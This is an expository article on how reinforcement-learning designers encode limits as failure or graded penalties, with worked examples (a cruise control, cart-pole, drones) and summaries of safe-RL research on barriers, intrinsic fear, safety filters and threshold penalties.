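# Hard and graded penalties for constraint violations in reinforcement learning

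## How a learning agent is told about a limit

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. After each action the agent receives a number, called the reward, and over many attempts it shifts towards the actions that brought more reward. Engineers train walking robots, power-network controllers and language models this way, and nearly all of these systems must stay within limits, such as a maximum joint speed, a voltage range or a maximum answer length.

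Designers usually tell a learning agent about a limit through a penalty, a negative term in the reward. A failure penalty is a fixed amount applied only when the agent enters a forbidden state. A graded penalty varies with how near the agent is to the limit, or how far past it. The choice between them affects how fast the agent learns, whether the trained controller stays within the limit, and how much performance it gives up.

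### A car with a speed limit

A cruise control that learns to drive on a motorway with a limit of 100 km/h is an example of a learning agent. Ten times a second, it measures the car's speed and the steepness of the road, which together make up the state. It then sets the throttle, which is the action. Its reward is the distance the car covers in that tenth of a second, so driving faster gives more reward. The policy is the rule that turns states into actions, and is now usually a neural network with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training the policy is partly random, so the throttle setting varies a little even in the same state. This lets the agent find out what else might work. One drive from start to finish is an episode. The book-length overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that control engineers call the agent a controller and the environment a plant.

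Training aims at the return, which adds up all the rewards still to come and gives later ones less weight:

G = r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + …

The discount factor γ, which lies between 0 and 1, makes later rewards and penalties count for less. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning*, with γ at 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17. The quantity 1 − γ can also be read as the chance at each step that everything stops and no further reward comes in. With γ at 0.95 and ten steps a second, the agent in effect plans about two seconds ahead, and a crash five seconds away counts for less than 8% of its nominal penalty.

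The value function gives the return that a policy can expect from each state, which lets a late penalty influence earlier actions. Once the agent has learned that driving a certain downhill stretch at full throttle tends to end above 100 km/h, it assigns that state a low value before any penalty arrives. Most of the systems considered here use policy gradient methods, which adjust the policy's parameters directly. These methods estimate the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the parameters raises the expected return fastest, and take a step in that direction.

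### What it means to keep a limit

A limit such as "do not exceed 100" can mean several things. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) collects seven mathematical versions, three of which matter most for choosing a penalty.

The strictest kind of limit is one the agent must never exceed. If c is the quantity under control and ξ is its limit, then P(c ≤ ξ) = 1 must hold at every step. A chance limit is looser and requires only that the probability of an episode containing any forbidden state stay below some figure, such as 1%. A cost budget limits the expected discounted total of violations per episode, E[c₀ + γ·c₁ + γ²·c₂ + …] ≤ ξ, where c now counts or measures the violation at each step.

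The same driving can satisfy one of these limits and break another. If a car makes 1,000 drives and speeds on ten of them, for a full minute each time, it fails the never-violate test but meets a 1% chance limit. It also meets a budget of one second per drive, since it averages 0.6 seconds of speeding. A second car that speeds for 0.6 seconds on every drive has the same average and meets the same budget, but it breaks any chance limit below 100%. A small enough budget does guarantee a chance limit, because the probability of at least one violation can never exceed the expected number of violating steps, an inequality that Wachi and colleagues use. A budget of 0.01 violating steps per drive therefore guarantees a chance of at most 1%. A chance limit gives no similar guarantee about the expected number of violating steps, as the first car shows by speeding rarely but for a full minute each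 time.

A penalty in the reward enforces none of the three by itself, because the agent will still violate the limit whenever doing so gains more reward than the penalty takes away. Finding the penalty size that matches a given budget is a separate problem, which multiplier methods solve by adjusting the penalty during training.

### Two senses of "graded"

A penalty can grow as the agent nears a limit. If the speed limit is 100 km/h, driving at 95 can bring a larger penalty than driving at 80, although both are legal. A penalty can also grow with the severity of a violation, so that 140 brings a larger penalty than 101. People call both kinds "graded" or "soft", but grading by severity gives the agent information only after it has broken the limit. Grading by nearness penalizes near-violations, the states and actions that keep the limit but lie close to it in distance, time or probability.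 Some violations, such as a robot going over the edge of a table, have no degrees of severity, so their penalties can be graded only by nearness.

A single penalty can apply both before and after a limit is crossed. In *Smoothness as a Constraint for Stable Humanoid Locomotion*, Panchal, Kleyko and colleagues (2026) train a humanoid robot with limits on quantities such as joint speed and acceleration. Their penalty is zero until a quantity reaches 70% of its limit, rises from there to the limit, and past the limit grows with the size of the violation. The point where a graded penalty starts, here 70% of the limit, is called its onset.

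### Five shapes

Let x be the car's speed as a fraction of the limit, so the limit is x = 1. The table lists five penalties, each of which the designer subtracts from the reward.

| Shape | Penalty at speed x | What the plot looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator (failure penalty) | 0 up to x = 1, then F | Flat at zero, a vertical step at the limit, flat again at height F |
| Linear past the limit | w·(x − 1) for x > 1, otherwise 0 | Flat, then a corner at the limit and a straight ramp |
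| Quadratic past the limit | w·(x − 1)² for x > 1, otherwise 0 | Flat, then a curve that leaves the limit with no slope and steepens |
| Logarithmic barrier | −m·ln(1 − x) for x < 1; undefined from x = 1 on | A gentle rise at low speed, ever steeper, infinite at the limit |
| Bounded barrier | 0 below the onset ρ; then w·[1 − (1 − u)^κ], with u = (x − ρ)/(1 − ρ), up to x = 1 | Flat, a corner at the onset, a quick rise that levels off at height w |

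The last two are barrier penalties, which start inside the permitted region and rise towards the limit. Panchal and colleagues derived the bounded one from the logarithmic one because a logarithmic barrier produces enormous gradients near the limit, which can make training unstable. They rescale the distance between onset and limit so that u runs from 0 to 1, take the usual barrier z = −ln(1 − u), and apply the function 1 − e^(−κz), which maps the barrier's infinite range to the range from 0 to 1. The logarithm and the exponential cancel, leaving 1 − (1 − u)^κ.

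As a side effect, the new curve rises fastest at the onset, where the danger is smallest, and flattens as it nears the limit. Its slope is κ(1 − u)^(κ−1)/(1 − ρ). With κ = 2 and an onset of 0.7, the slope is 6.7 at the onset, 3.3 at 85% of the limit, and zero at the limit. Going from 71% to 73% of the limit therefore raises the penalty about fourteen times as much as going from 97% to 99%.

### One small problem, worked through

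A simple task with a limit is to maximise x subject to x ≤ 1, and the answer is x = 1. If we remove the limit and subtract a penalty instead, where the maximum falls depends on the penalty.

With the quadratic penalty the agent maximises x − w(x − 1)² beyond the limit. The slope is 1 − 2w(x − 1), which reaches zero at

x = 1 + 1/(2w).

The best speed is past the limit for every finite w. It is 1.1 with a weight of 5 and 1.01 with a weight of 50. As the plot shows, the quadratic curve is almost flat just past the limit, so a very small violation adds almost no penalty while the reward for extra speed stays the same.

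The linear penalty has slope w as soon as x passes the limit of 1. If w is above 1, any further increase in x adds more penalty than reward, so the maximum is at exactly x = 1, whether w is 2 or 200. If w is below 1, the penalty grows more slowly than the reward, and the agent accelerates indefinitely.

Optimisation theorists call a penalty exact if, for some finite weight, the penalised problem has the same solutions as the original. The linear penalty is exact and the quadratic one is not. *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) states that smooth penalties typically need a weight that goes to infinity, and that only certain penalties with a corner work with a finite one. The difference depends on the penalty's slope at the limit. The paper also describes a mixed penalty, part linear and part quadratic. In the small problem above, such a penalty is exact if its linear part has a slope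 above 1.

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, prove that a linear penalty is exact once its weight reaches the largest Lagrange multiplier of the problem. A Lagrange multiplier is the rate at which the best achievable reward rises as the limit is relaxed slightly. Here it is 1, because moving the limit from 1 to 1.1 would gain 0.1. Their theorem allows the weight to equal the multiplier, but in this example a weight of exactly 1 leaves a tie between x = 1 and all larger values, so the weight has to be greater than 1. Zhang and colleagues also prove that the worst-case error of their practical algorithm, which has to work from samples of the previous policy, grows in proportion to the weight. Nobody knows the multiplier in advance on a real task, and designers who choose a huge weight for that reason risk a larger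 error.

The corner also has drawbacks. The textbook chapter *Penalty and Augmented Lagrangian Methods* says that exact penalties often need only one optimisation where others need a sequence, but that their lack of smoothness may create complications. In the example, suppose w = 10 and each step moves the agent by 0.01 times the slope. Below the limit, the agent moves up by 0.01 per step. Once it passes the limit, the next step moves it back by 0.09, and the climb starts again.

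A logarithmic barrier errs on the other side. The agent maximises x + m·ln(1 − x), the slope is 1 − m/(1 − x), and the maximum lies at

x = 1 − m.

The course handout *Numerical Optimization* uses the same problem to introduce barriers, minimising −x + 1 − μ·ln(1 − x). With the weight μ set to 0.1, the car stays at 90% of the limit. A smaller weight closes the gap, but almost all of the barrier's rise then occurs very close to the limit, where the slopes are extreme. Such a barrier also needs a starting policy that already stays within the limit, since the logarithm is undefined beyond it. Zhang and colleagues list this as a drawback because an untrained agent often doesn't comply.

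The bounded barrier behaves less predictably. Because its curve flattens as it rises, reward minus penalty dips in the middle of the margin and is highest at one of the two ends. With an onset of 0.7, the car stays at the onset, 70% of the limit, if the height w is above 0.3. If w is below 0.3, the car goes all the way to the limit, and a steep enough penalty beyond the limit has to stop it there. No setting makes it settle in between, at 90% for example. A designer who subtracts this penalty from the reward should expect the jump from one end to the other. These figures do not apply to Panchal and colleagues' robot, because they use the curve as the probability that the episode ends and do not subtract it from the reward.

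A penalty can also act throughout the permitted region, with no point at which it starts. *Leaky* versions of the linear penalty keep a constant slope below the limit, which in effect gives the agent a bonus for staying further from it. *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that this bonus can outweigh the task reward and make agents so cautious that they never reach their goal. It instead uses a curve called CELU, which equals α(e^(y/α) − 1) inside the limit (where y is negative) and continues as a straight line outside. Far inside the limit, the curve levels off at −α, so the agent gains almost nothing by staying further back. If this penalty has a weight w above 1, the car settles at 1 − α·ln(w), a short, adjustable distance below the limit. With w = 2 and α = 0.1, it settles at 93% of the limit.

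The remaining penalty, the indicator, has zero slope on both sides of the limit. The slope of reward minus penalty is therefore 1 everywhere except at the jump, and a method that only follows slopes will go past the limit. The size of the penalty still affects where the true maximum lies. If the car's top speed is 1.5, driving at top speed gains 0.5 over obeying the limit, so the failure penalty must exceed 0.5 before obeying is best. Many tasks have such a threshold penalty, above which every optimal policy avoids failure wherever it can.

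### Why a flat penalty can still teach

Going by slopes alone, nobody should ever train an agent with a failure penalty. Plenty of people do, and it often works, because most reinforcement learners never differentiate the reward. The classic recipe, REINFORCE, estimates the gradient like this, in the notation of Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026), in *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?*:

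estimate = average over episodes τ of (R(τ) − b) · ∇ log p(τ; θ)

The agent runs a batch of episodes and subtracts a baseline b, roughly the total reward it expects, from each episode's total reward R. Episodes with rewards above the baseline become more probable, and the others less. The derivative ∇ applies to the log-probability of the episode under parameters θ. R can be discontinuous because it enters only as a number.

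Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues (2022), in *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?*, illustrate this with a step function that jumps from 0 to 1. They add Gaussian noise to the input and estimate the gradient of the average outcome in two ways. The first differentiates the step at each sample and gets zero every time. This agreement makes the estimate look certain, but it is wrong because averaging over the noise turns the step into a smooth S-shaped curve whose slope is nowhere zero. The second, REINFORCE, gets that slope right on average because it compares samples on different sides of the jump.

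The same thing happens to the car. Suppose the agent aims for a speed a, and the actual speed varies around a with a standard deviation of 0.05. With a failure penalty of 1, the best aim is about 0.90, and the car exceeds the limit on about 2% of tries. A penalty of 10 lowers the best aim to 0.85 and the rate to about 0.15%. So when there is noise, the hard signal makes the agent aim below the limit, much as a barrier would.

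The result for the linear penalty also no longer holds under noise. If the penalty applies to each noisy try, the best target speed is the one at which the chance of speeding equals 1/w, so a weight of 2 leaves half of all tries above the limit and a weight of 10 leaves a tenth. The theorem of Zhang and colleagues still holds because they apply the linear penalty after averaging, to the expected total cost. Their penalty exactly enforces a budget on that expected cost, which is a much weaker constraint than never speeding.

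All of this describes averages over endless tries. An actual learner has a finite batch, and what it can learn from a failure penalty depends on how often the samples in that batch differ. For the car, with batches of 100 tries:

| Aim | Chance that one try exceeds the limit | Chance that a batch of 100 contains no violation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 16% | practically 0 |
| 0.90 | 2.3% | 10% |
| 0.85 | 0.13% | 87% |
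| 0.80 | 0.003% | 99.7% |

At an aim of 0.80 the failure penalty has become a sparse signal, zero on almost every step, so most experience gives the agent no information about the limit. The agent sees only the reward for speed and raises its aim until violations reappear. A larger penalty doesn't make violations more frequent, but it increases the disruption from the rare batch that contains one. Suh and colleagues give a simplified example, a quantity that equals 0 with probability 1 − β and 1/β with probability β. Its mean is always 1 and its variance is 1/β − 1. If β is one in a thousand, about nine in ten batches of 100 samples contain only zeros, and the rest have an average of 10 or more.

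The same difficulty appears with language models. *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (2023) proves that the expected gradient for a prompt is close to zero whenever the rewards of the model's sampled answers have a small standard deviation, even if the average reward is poor. The result extends to PPO, a widely used policy gradient method. Optimisers that rescale the gradient do not help much, because prompts whose rewards vary still contribute most of the batch's gradient.

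A fixed penalty teaches the agent nothing about the limit when every try exceeds it, just as when none does. A car that starts training with an aim of 1.2 exceeds the limit on nearly every try. Each try then receives the same penalty F, which the baseline cancels, leaving only the reward for going faster. Grading the penalty by severity helps immediately, because a try at 1.15 receives a smaller penalty than a try at 1.25.

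Replacing the jump with a ramp doesn't help if the ramp is too narrow. Onoda and colleagues study an S-shaped curve as they make it steeper. The curve stays mathematically smooth, but nearly all of its slope sits in a narrow strip, and a small batch can miss that strip and give a gradient estimate that looks precise but is badly wrong. They are concerned with methods that differentiate the curve. For a learner that only compares outcomes, a ramp much narrower than the scatter of its tries is hardly distinguishable from a jump. The width of a graded penalty therefore needs to be judged against that scatter. For the car that aims at 0.80, a penalty that starts at 0.7 applies to about 98 tries in 100 and differs for each speed, whereas the failure penalty applied to roughly one try in 32,000.

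## Pole balancing: a signal that comes only at failure

In the motorway example, the penalty arrived in the same tenth of a second as the speeding, but in many tasks it arrives long after the mistake that caused it. The classic test case is the cart-pole task, in which a pole is hinged to the top of a small cart on a short track. The controller pushes the cart left or right with a fixed force many times a second. If the pole falls or the cart leaves the track, the trial ends and the controller receives −1. It receives 0 on every other step.

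The only signal is a penalty at failure, so the signal is sparse. The pole may have been impossible to save for some time before it passes the angle that counts as a fall, and the mistaken push may have come dozens of steps earlier. Working out how much each earlier push contributed to the fall is the credit assignment problem.

### From BOXES to the learned critic

Donald Michie and R. A. Chambers worked on this task in 1968 with a program called BOXES. It divided the situations (position and speed of the cart, angle and angular speed of the pole) into a coarse grid of boxes and kept a separate record for each one. After each failure, it penalized the pushes it had made, most heavily the most recent ones. After about 600 trials, it could balance the pole for 72,000 steps.

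Blaming pushes by how recent they were is crude, because the last push before a fall may have been the right one, made too late. BOXES also learned nothing until a trial ended. Barto, Sutton and Anderson (1983), in *Neuronlike Adaptive Elements That Can Solve Difficult Learning Control Problems*, kept the boxes but used two learning elements. One, now known as the actor, chose the pushes. The other, the critic, learned to predict for each box how much discounted failure lay ahead. At every step the critic compared its new prediction with its previous one and sent the actor an internal signal:

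internal signal = r + γ·p(new box) − p(old box)

Here r is the outside signal (0 or −1), γ is the discount factor and p is the critic's prediction, which counts as 0 once the trial ends.

A simplified run with γ = 0.95 shows how this produces feedback before a failure. All predictions start at 0. The first fall gives an internal signal of −1, and if the critic corrects half of each error, its prediction for the last box drops to −0.5. The next time the cart moves into that box from a neighbouring one, the signal is 0.95 × (−0.5) = −0.475, even without a fall. The neighbouring box's prediction then drops too, and over later trials the negative predictions spread to earlier boxes. Recoveries produce a positive internal signal, even though the only outside signal is a punishment. For example, a push that takes the cart from a box with a prediction of −0.6 to one with −0.2 produces 0.95 × (−0.2)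 + 0.6 = +0.41. Once the prediction for a box reaches −1, a fall from that box produces a signal of 0, because it was fully predicted.

With this rule alone, a warning moves back only one box per visit. The 1983 design was faster because each box kept a fading trace of how recently the cart had been there, and every internal signal adjusted all the recently visited boxes in proportion to their traces. Within 100 trials, the system balanced the pole for over 60,000 steps, about 20 minutes of simulated time. BOXES needed about six times as many trials for a similar result, though the two simulations differed in detail.

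Jervis and Fallside (1992), in *Pole Balancing on a Real Rig Using a Reinforcement Learning Controller*, tested the 1983 controller on a physical pendulum, where it also improved as it learned. Sutton (1988) generalized the critic's rule into a family of temporal-difference methods and identified Arthur Samuel's 1959 checkers program as a forerunner. Such critics are now standard in reinforcement learning, including in most uses of PPO. They give the agent a graded signal without changing the task, because they only estimate what the failure penalty already implies.

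### How the signal fades

Even with a perfect critic, discounting weakens the signal from a future failure. The table shows the present value of a single −1 at different numbers of steps before failure.

| Steps until failure | Value now, γ = 0.95 | Value now, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | −0.774 | −0.951 |
| 20 | −0.358 | −0.818 |
| 50 | −0.077 | −0.605 |
| 100 | −0.006 | −0.366 |

The agent chooses between two pushes by comparing their values, and the difference between those values is even smaller. Delaying a fall from step 50 to step 51 improves the value by only 0.004, which an error of 0.01 in the critic's estimate can hide. Delaying it from step 5 to step 6 improves the value by 0.039, about ten times as much.

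Raising the discount factor to 0.99 makes the failure penalty affect states further from the fall. But delaying the fall by one step then changes the return less when the fall is 5 steps away (by 0.010) and only slightly more when it is 50 steps away (by 0.006).

### Why a good controller forgets

As with the car, failures become rarer as the controller improves. An untrained controller that pushes at random drops the pole within a few dozen steps, while one that balances it for 60,000 steps fails only once in that time.

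This did little harm in 1983, because a box kept its old value after the cart stopped visiting it. A neural network uses the same parameters for all states, so training on safe states can change its predictions for dangerous states the agent no longer visits. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) studied this in the deep Q-network (DQN), which estimates the return of each available action. A DQN trains on random samples from a buffer of past experience. Once the failures have dropped out of the buffer, nothing in the training data discourages the agent from repeating them, however large the penalty.

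Their simplest demonstration is a game called Adventure Seeker. A player stands on a slope at a position between 0 and 1, moves 0.01 left or right each turn with some random noise, and earns a reward equal to the position. The game ends if the player falls off either end. The solution is to climb to some point and then turn back. The DQN quickly found a good policy, but with further training it began always moving right and went over the edge. On cart-pole, it settled into a constant rate of failures.

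### Intrinsic fear

Lipton and colleagues' remedy is a second network, the fear model, which learns to recognise states that come shortly before a failure. It works like this:

1. When a failure occurs, the program stores the last k states before it in a danger buffer and the earlier states of that episode in a safe buffer. The number k is the fear radius.
2. After every step, the fear model trains on a batch drawn half from the danger buffer, with label 1, and half from the safe buffer, with label 0. The danger buffer keeps its contents, which is affordable because failures are few.
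3. The program subtracts the fear model's output F, a number between 0 and 1, from the value that the DQN learns to predict. Without fear, that target is the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. With fear, it is lower by λ·F(next state), where λ is the fear factor. If the next state is a failure, the program subtracts the whole of λ.
4. The fear factor rises gradually from 0 to its full value, which made training more stable.

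The output F is only loosely a probability. Half of every training batch consists of dangerous states, so F overstates the risk when danger is rare. If 1% of all states precede a failure, a state equally typical of both buffers gets an output of 0.5, although its true risk is 1%.

The earlier signal is also much larger. Suppose F is 1 on the last 20 states before a fall and 0 elsewhere, with λ = 1 and γ = 0.95. Fifty steps before the fall, the failure penalty alone has a discounted value of −0.077. Adding the penalties on those 20 states brings the total to −2.8, about 37 times as large.

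On Adventure Seeker, with a radius of k = 5 and λ = 40, every agent with a fear model stopped falling within 14 runs. Cart-pole needed a longer radius. With a short one, some runs survived for millions of steps while others kept failing. In the bad runs, the fear model predicted danger for exactly the five moves before each failure. These were doomed states, where no action could prevent failure. A penalty there can't help the agent choose, since it gets the penalty whatever it does. In the better runs, the model's output often lay between 0.1 and 0.5, and Lipton and colleagues suspect that these gradations between mild and certain danger made the signal more useful. With the radius set to 20, the agents with fear models far outperformed the plain DQN.

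They also tried training the DQN more often on its stored failures, without a fear model, but this did no better than the plain DQN. In these tests, extra training on failures was therefore not enough, and the agents also needed a warning some distance before a failure.

The experiments on three Atari games used k = 5 and λ = 0.5 and counted every lost life as a failure. In Asteroids, the agent with fear scored more and lost fewer lives than the plain DQN. In Freeway, where a chicken scores only by crossing a busy road, the plain DQN scored no points in the time allowed, while the agent with fear learned to cross. In Seaquest, the agent with fear scored more but lost lives at a similar rate. A penalty before failure can evidently speed up learning without making the trained agent safer.

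### What fear does to the best policy

Unlike a critic, the fear term changes the task, and it isn't a kind of reward shaping that provably preserves the best policy. Lipton and colleagues show that if rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the original best policy visits the danger zone with probability at most ε, then the new best policy loses at most λ·ε of average reward per step. The original policy is still available, and the fear penalty lowers its average reward by at most λ·ε, so the new best policy's average reward after penalties must be at least the original's unpenalized average minus λ·ε. Its reward without penalties can only be higher.

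With λ = 0.5 and ε = 2%, the loss is at most 0.01 per step. With the factor of 40 used on Adventure Seeker, the same ε allows a loss of 0.8 out of a possible 1, so the bound guarantees very little. Whether ε is small also depends on the task. A good cart-pole controller doesn't need to go near a fall. On Adventure Seeker's slope, however, the reward is highest just before the edge. Lipton and colleagues also mention a robot barber that earns more reward the closer it shaves, up to the point where it cuts the customer. In such tasks the best policy works near the limit, so a wide fear radius penalises it.

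A second theorem covers errors in the fear model, whose effect shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of training examples. The proof contains a constant of 3,200, multiplied by a measure of how many patterns the classifier could fit. If that measure is 1,000, which is small for a neural network, the bound on the error falls below 100% only after more than three million examples.

*Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning* (2025) removed the need to fail first. The agent sees a simulated pavement through a camera and has to reach a goal. Stepping into the street ends the episode without a penalty. Before training, Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues showed a fear model 38 short image sequences of approaching the street and 38 harmless ones. During training, the agent received a penalty whenever its last few images resembled the street sequences closely enough to pass a threshold.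 They also tested a fear model from their earlier work, which judges single images and always gives some penalty. All agents trained with PPO for 1,000 episodes of at most 150 steps.

| Fear penalty | Average episode length | Average fear penalty per episode | Average task reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 115 | 0 | 0 |
| Single image, always on | 61 | −29.6 | 0.000 |
| Threshold 0.25 | 129 | −6.2 | 0.001 |
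| Threshold 0.60 | 135 | −3.6 | 0.000 |
| Threshold 0.95 | 108 | −9.5 | 0.001 |

The always-on penalty nearly halved the agent's survival time. It subtracted about half a point per step, so within two or three steps the agent lost more than it could gain by reaching the goal, and walking into the street was the quickest way to stop the penalty. A graded penalty can therefore teach an agent to fail sooner if staying alive loses more reward than failing. The two lower thresholds kept the agent out of the street for longer than no penalty did, but none of the agents learned the task. An earlier method that started from a known optimal policy had reached an average reward of 0.769.

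### Searching the neighbourhood for violations

A fear model still has to learn from examples which states are dangerous. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning by Verifying Task-Level Properties* (Marchesini, Marzari and colleagues, 2023) instead bases the penalty on what the policy would do in states near the current one. The robot, a small wheeled Turtlebot3, finds its way to a goal using 11 laser distance readings and no map. The designer writes rules such as "if there is an obstacle close in front, do not go forward", and each rule covers a region of possible readings. When the robot enters such a region, the program samples random states from it and runs the policy network on them. The penalty is the share of those states for which the network outputs the forbidden action.

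If the policy would drive forward in 80 of 100 sampled states, the penalty is 0.8, and it falls towards zero as the policy improves across the region. The penalty depends on the policy's behaviour rather than on distance from the limit, as the barrier penalties of the previous section do. Sampling requires no extra driving and causes no extra collisions. If the robot crashes in a situation that no rule covers, the program adds a rule forbidding that action in a small box around that state.

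Sampling was accurate enough. Averaged over three rules, an exact verification tool found violations in 76.53% of the regions and took over two and a half minutes. A sample of 100 states gave an estimate of 76.00% in about 0.05 seconds.

Marchesini and colleagues compared this penalty with a fixed penalty for each collision. A third method, Lagrangian PPO, adjusted its penalty during training to meet a cost budget. In the main tests the robots could drive through obstacles, so cutting straight through one could pay off. The trained policies then had to cope with a larger room and obstacles they had not seen before:

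| Training | Goals reached | Collision cost |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 10.0 | 52.0 |
| Fixed penalty per collision | 6.4 | 25.5 |
| Neighbourhood penalty | 7.7 | 17.9 |
| Lagrangian PPO | 2.5 | 18.2 |

The neighbourhood penalty cut the collision cost by 30% compared with the fixed penalty, and the robots reached 20% more goals. These figures come from the best model of each training run. The gain in the training rooms was smaller when measured with the exact verification tool. The violation score, summed over the three rules, fell from 1.21 to 1.11 with fixed obstacles and from 0.44 to 0.31 with moving ones.

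Some of the advantage comes from the designer's knowledge of the distance at which the robot can still turn away, which is built into the rules. With the fixed penalty, the agent has to discover that distance. When Marchesini and colleagues replaced the tailored regions with boxes of one fixed size, the robot did worse, but still better than with the fixed penalty. On a simulated drone with no handwritten rules, the method still gave the best balance of reward and cost of those they compared.

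### Penalising a safety filter's corrections

If engineers have a good model of the machine, they can place a safety filter between the agent and the motors. The filter simulates each proposed action a short way ahead. If the action would break a limit during that time or later, the filter replaces it with the closest action that keeps the machine safe. The size of this correction can serve as a graded penalty, since it measures how unsafe the proposed action was and is available before any violation happens.

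In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) tested this on a small quadrotor drone, the Crazyflie 2.0. In simulation, the drone had to fly a figure-eight in five seconds, with a reward of at most 1 on each of 250 steps. The position limits were 5% tighter than the path, so perfect tracking would have broken them. They trained two groups of controllers with PPO. One group trained without the filter and received a failure penalty β on every step that violated a constraint. The other trained with the filter, started every episode from a safe state and received a penalty of α times the squared size of each correction.

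| Training penalty | Return with filter | Return without filter | Input rate of change | Training steps in violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0 | 200.2 | 222.1 | 16.4 | 82.8% |
| β = 0.01 | 208.3 | 229.0 | 10.0 | 78.0% |
| β = 0.1 | 210.3 | 222.2 | 4.7 | 67.0% |
| β = 1 | 199.1 | 206.8 | 3.2 | 74.5% |
| α = 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 | 9.4 | 0.23% |
| α = 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 | 7.5 | 0.22% |
| α = 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 | 3.8 | 0.22% |
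| α = 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 | 3.0 | 0.22% |

With the filter on, the best correction penalty beat the best failure penalty by about 2%, far less than the spread of about 14 points in each figure. The correction penalty was easier to tune, however, because it worked over a thousandfold range of weights, whereas training with a failure penalty above 1 did not converge. Larger weights reduced the rate of change in the inputs in both groups. A high rate means jerky flight, often because the controller keeps pushing against the filter.

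The weight has its main effect in the column without the filter. With α at 0.1 or 1, the controller had come to depend on the filter, and its return collapsed when Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues switched the filter off. The squared penalty is almost flat for small corrections, and a corrected action still earned the full tracking reward, so the agent lost little reward by proposing unsafe actions. With α = 10, the controller flew equally well with or without the filter, and its return was less than 2% below the best. It still sometimes broke the limits without the filter. No controller broke them in the final tests with the filter on.

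The two groups differ in three ways (the filter, the safe starts and the penalty), so the table can't show how much the graded penalty alone contributes. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues report that the squared size of the correction worked best among the penalties they tried, but they give no figures for the others. The fastest-learning controller without the filter took 1.8 times as many steps to pass a return of 200 as the fastest-learning one with it, but each step with the filter took about five times as long to compute.

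On a real drone, where the maximum return was 375, controllers trained with no penalty scored 263.5, those with β = 1 scored 311.7, and those with α = 1 scored 316.1. A plain failure penalty was therefore enough to get most of the gain. The filter helped mainly during training, where violations fell from 14.3% of steps with β = 1 to 6.3% with α = 1 and 2.7% with α = 10.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (Wagener, Boots and Cheng, 2021) had introduced a stricter method, SAILR, that prevents this dependence. SAILR overrides an action if it is riskier than what a trusted backup controller would do, by more than a set margin. The backup then takes over the machine, but for the agent the episode ends there with a reward of −1. The agent collects nothing from the rescue, so it has no reason to rely on one. The penalty is again fixed, but the agent receives it when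 it first proposes an unsafe action instead of at the crash.

Wagener and colleagues prove that the trained policy stays nearly as safe as the backup controller after the overrides are switched off, if training comes close to the best policy and the risk estimates are good. The loss in return depends on how often the best policy would itself trigger an override. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a maximum return of 100, a 1% chance of an override lowers the return by at most 2 points.

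In this scheme, any penalty, however small, makes the best policy avoid overrides entirely, as long as the rule allows at least one action in every state. If the rule blocked every action in some states, this would no longer hold, because an agent could collect enough reward on the way there to outweigh any fixed penalty.

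## A robot on a shelf and a satellite in orbit: how large a failure penalty must be

An ordinary failure penalty, unlike the one in SAILR, arrives some time after the mistake that led to the failure. In the meantime the agent may keep collecting reward, and discounting shrinks the penalty.

Designers mostly choose the size of a failure penalty by judgement. In *Nonholonomic Narrow Dead-End Escape with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a small car that must escape a dead end loses 500 points for a crash and 100 for a lesser collision, so that safety "clearly dominates" the other terms. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) proves when such a penalty works and how large it has to be.

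### The theorem

A state is recoverable if some way of acting from there avoids failure forever. Any other state in which failure has not yet happened is doomed. For example, a robot that has rolled off a shelf but not yet hit the ground is in a doomed state. Control theorists call the set of recoverable states the viability kernel. A policy is safe if it never fails from any recoverable state.

The theorem assumes that the same action in the same state always has the same result, that rewards are bounded, and that there is a longest time T the agent can spend in doomed states before it fails. Under these assumptions, there is a finite threshold penalty above which every optimal policy is safe and earns as much reward as any safe policy can. Raising the penalty further does not change which policies are optimal. The theorem covers only tasks that allow no failure, because when a task permits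 some risk, no penalty is certain to produce the right amount of it.

The argument is in continuous time, where a reward t units of time away is multiplied by e^(−t/τ). The time constant τ determines the discount factor per unit of time, γ = e^(−1/τ).

1. From a doomed state, failure comes within time T, so a penalty p takes at least p·e^(−T/τ) off the value of that state. The reward on the way down is bounded. A large enough p therefore pushes the value of every doomed state as low as the designer likes.
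2. From a recoverable state, a safe policy never incurs the penalty. The best safe return from there doesn't depend on p, and since rewards are bounded and discounted, it can't fall below some fixed figure.
3. At some finite p, then, even the best doomed state is worth less than the worst recoverable one.
4. Take any policy that fails from a recoverable state. Build a second policy that copies it until just before it leaves the recoverable states and then switches to a safe policy. The second collects the same reward up to that moment and has a better future, so the first was not optimal.
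5. Every optimal policy is therefore safe. None of them ever incurs the penalty, so its exact size no longer matters.

The resulting formula is

p* = (R·τ − V_min)·e^(T/τ) − R·τ

where R is the highest reward available in a doomed state and V_min is the value of the worst recoverable state under the best safe policy. (In discrete time, the formula also has to allow for the reward on the step when the agent leaves the recoverable states.) Any penalty above p* is enough, but on many tasks a smaller one would do, since step 3 compares the best doomed state with the worst recoverable one even if no action leads from one to the other.

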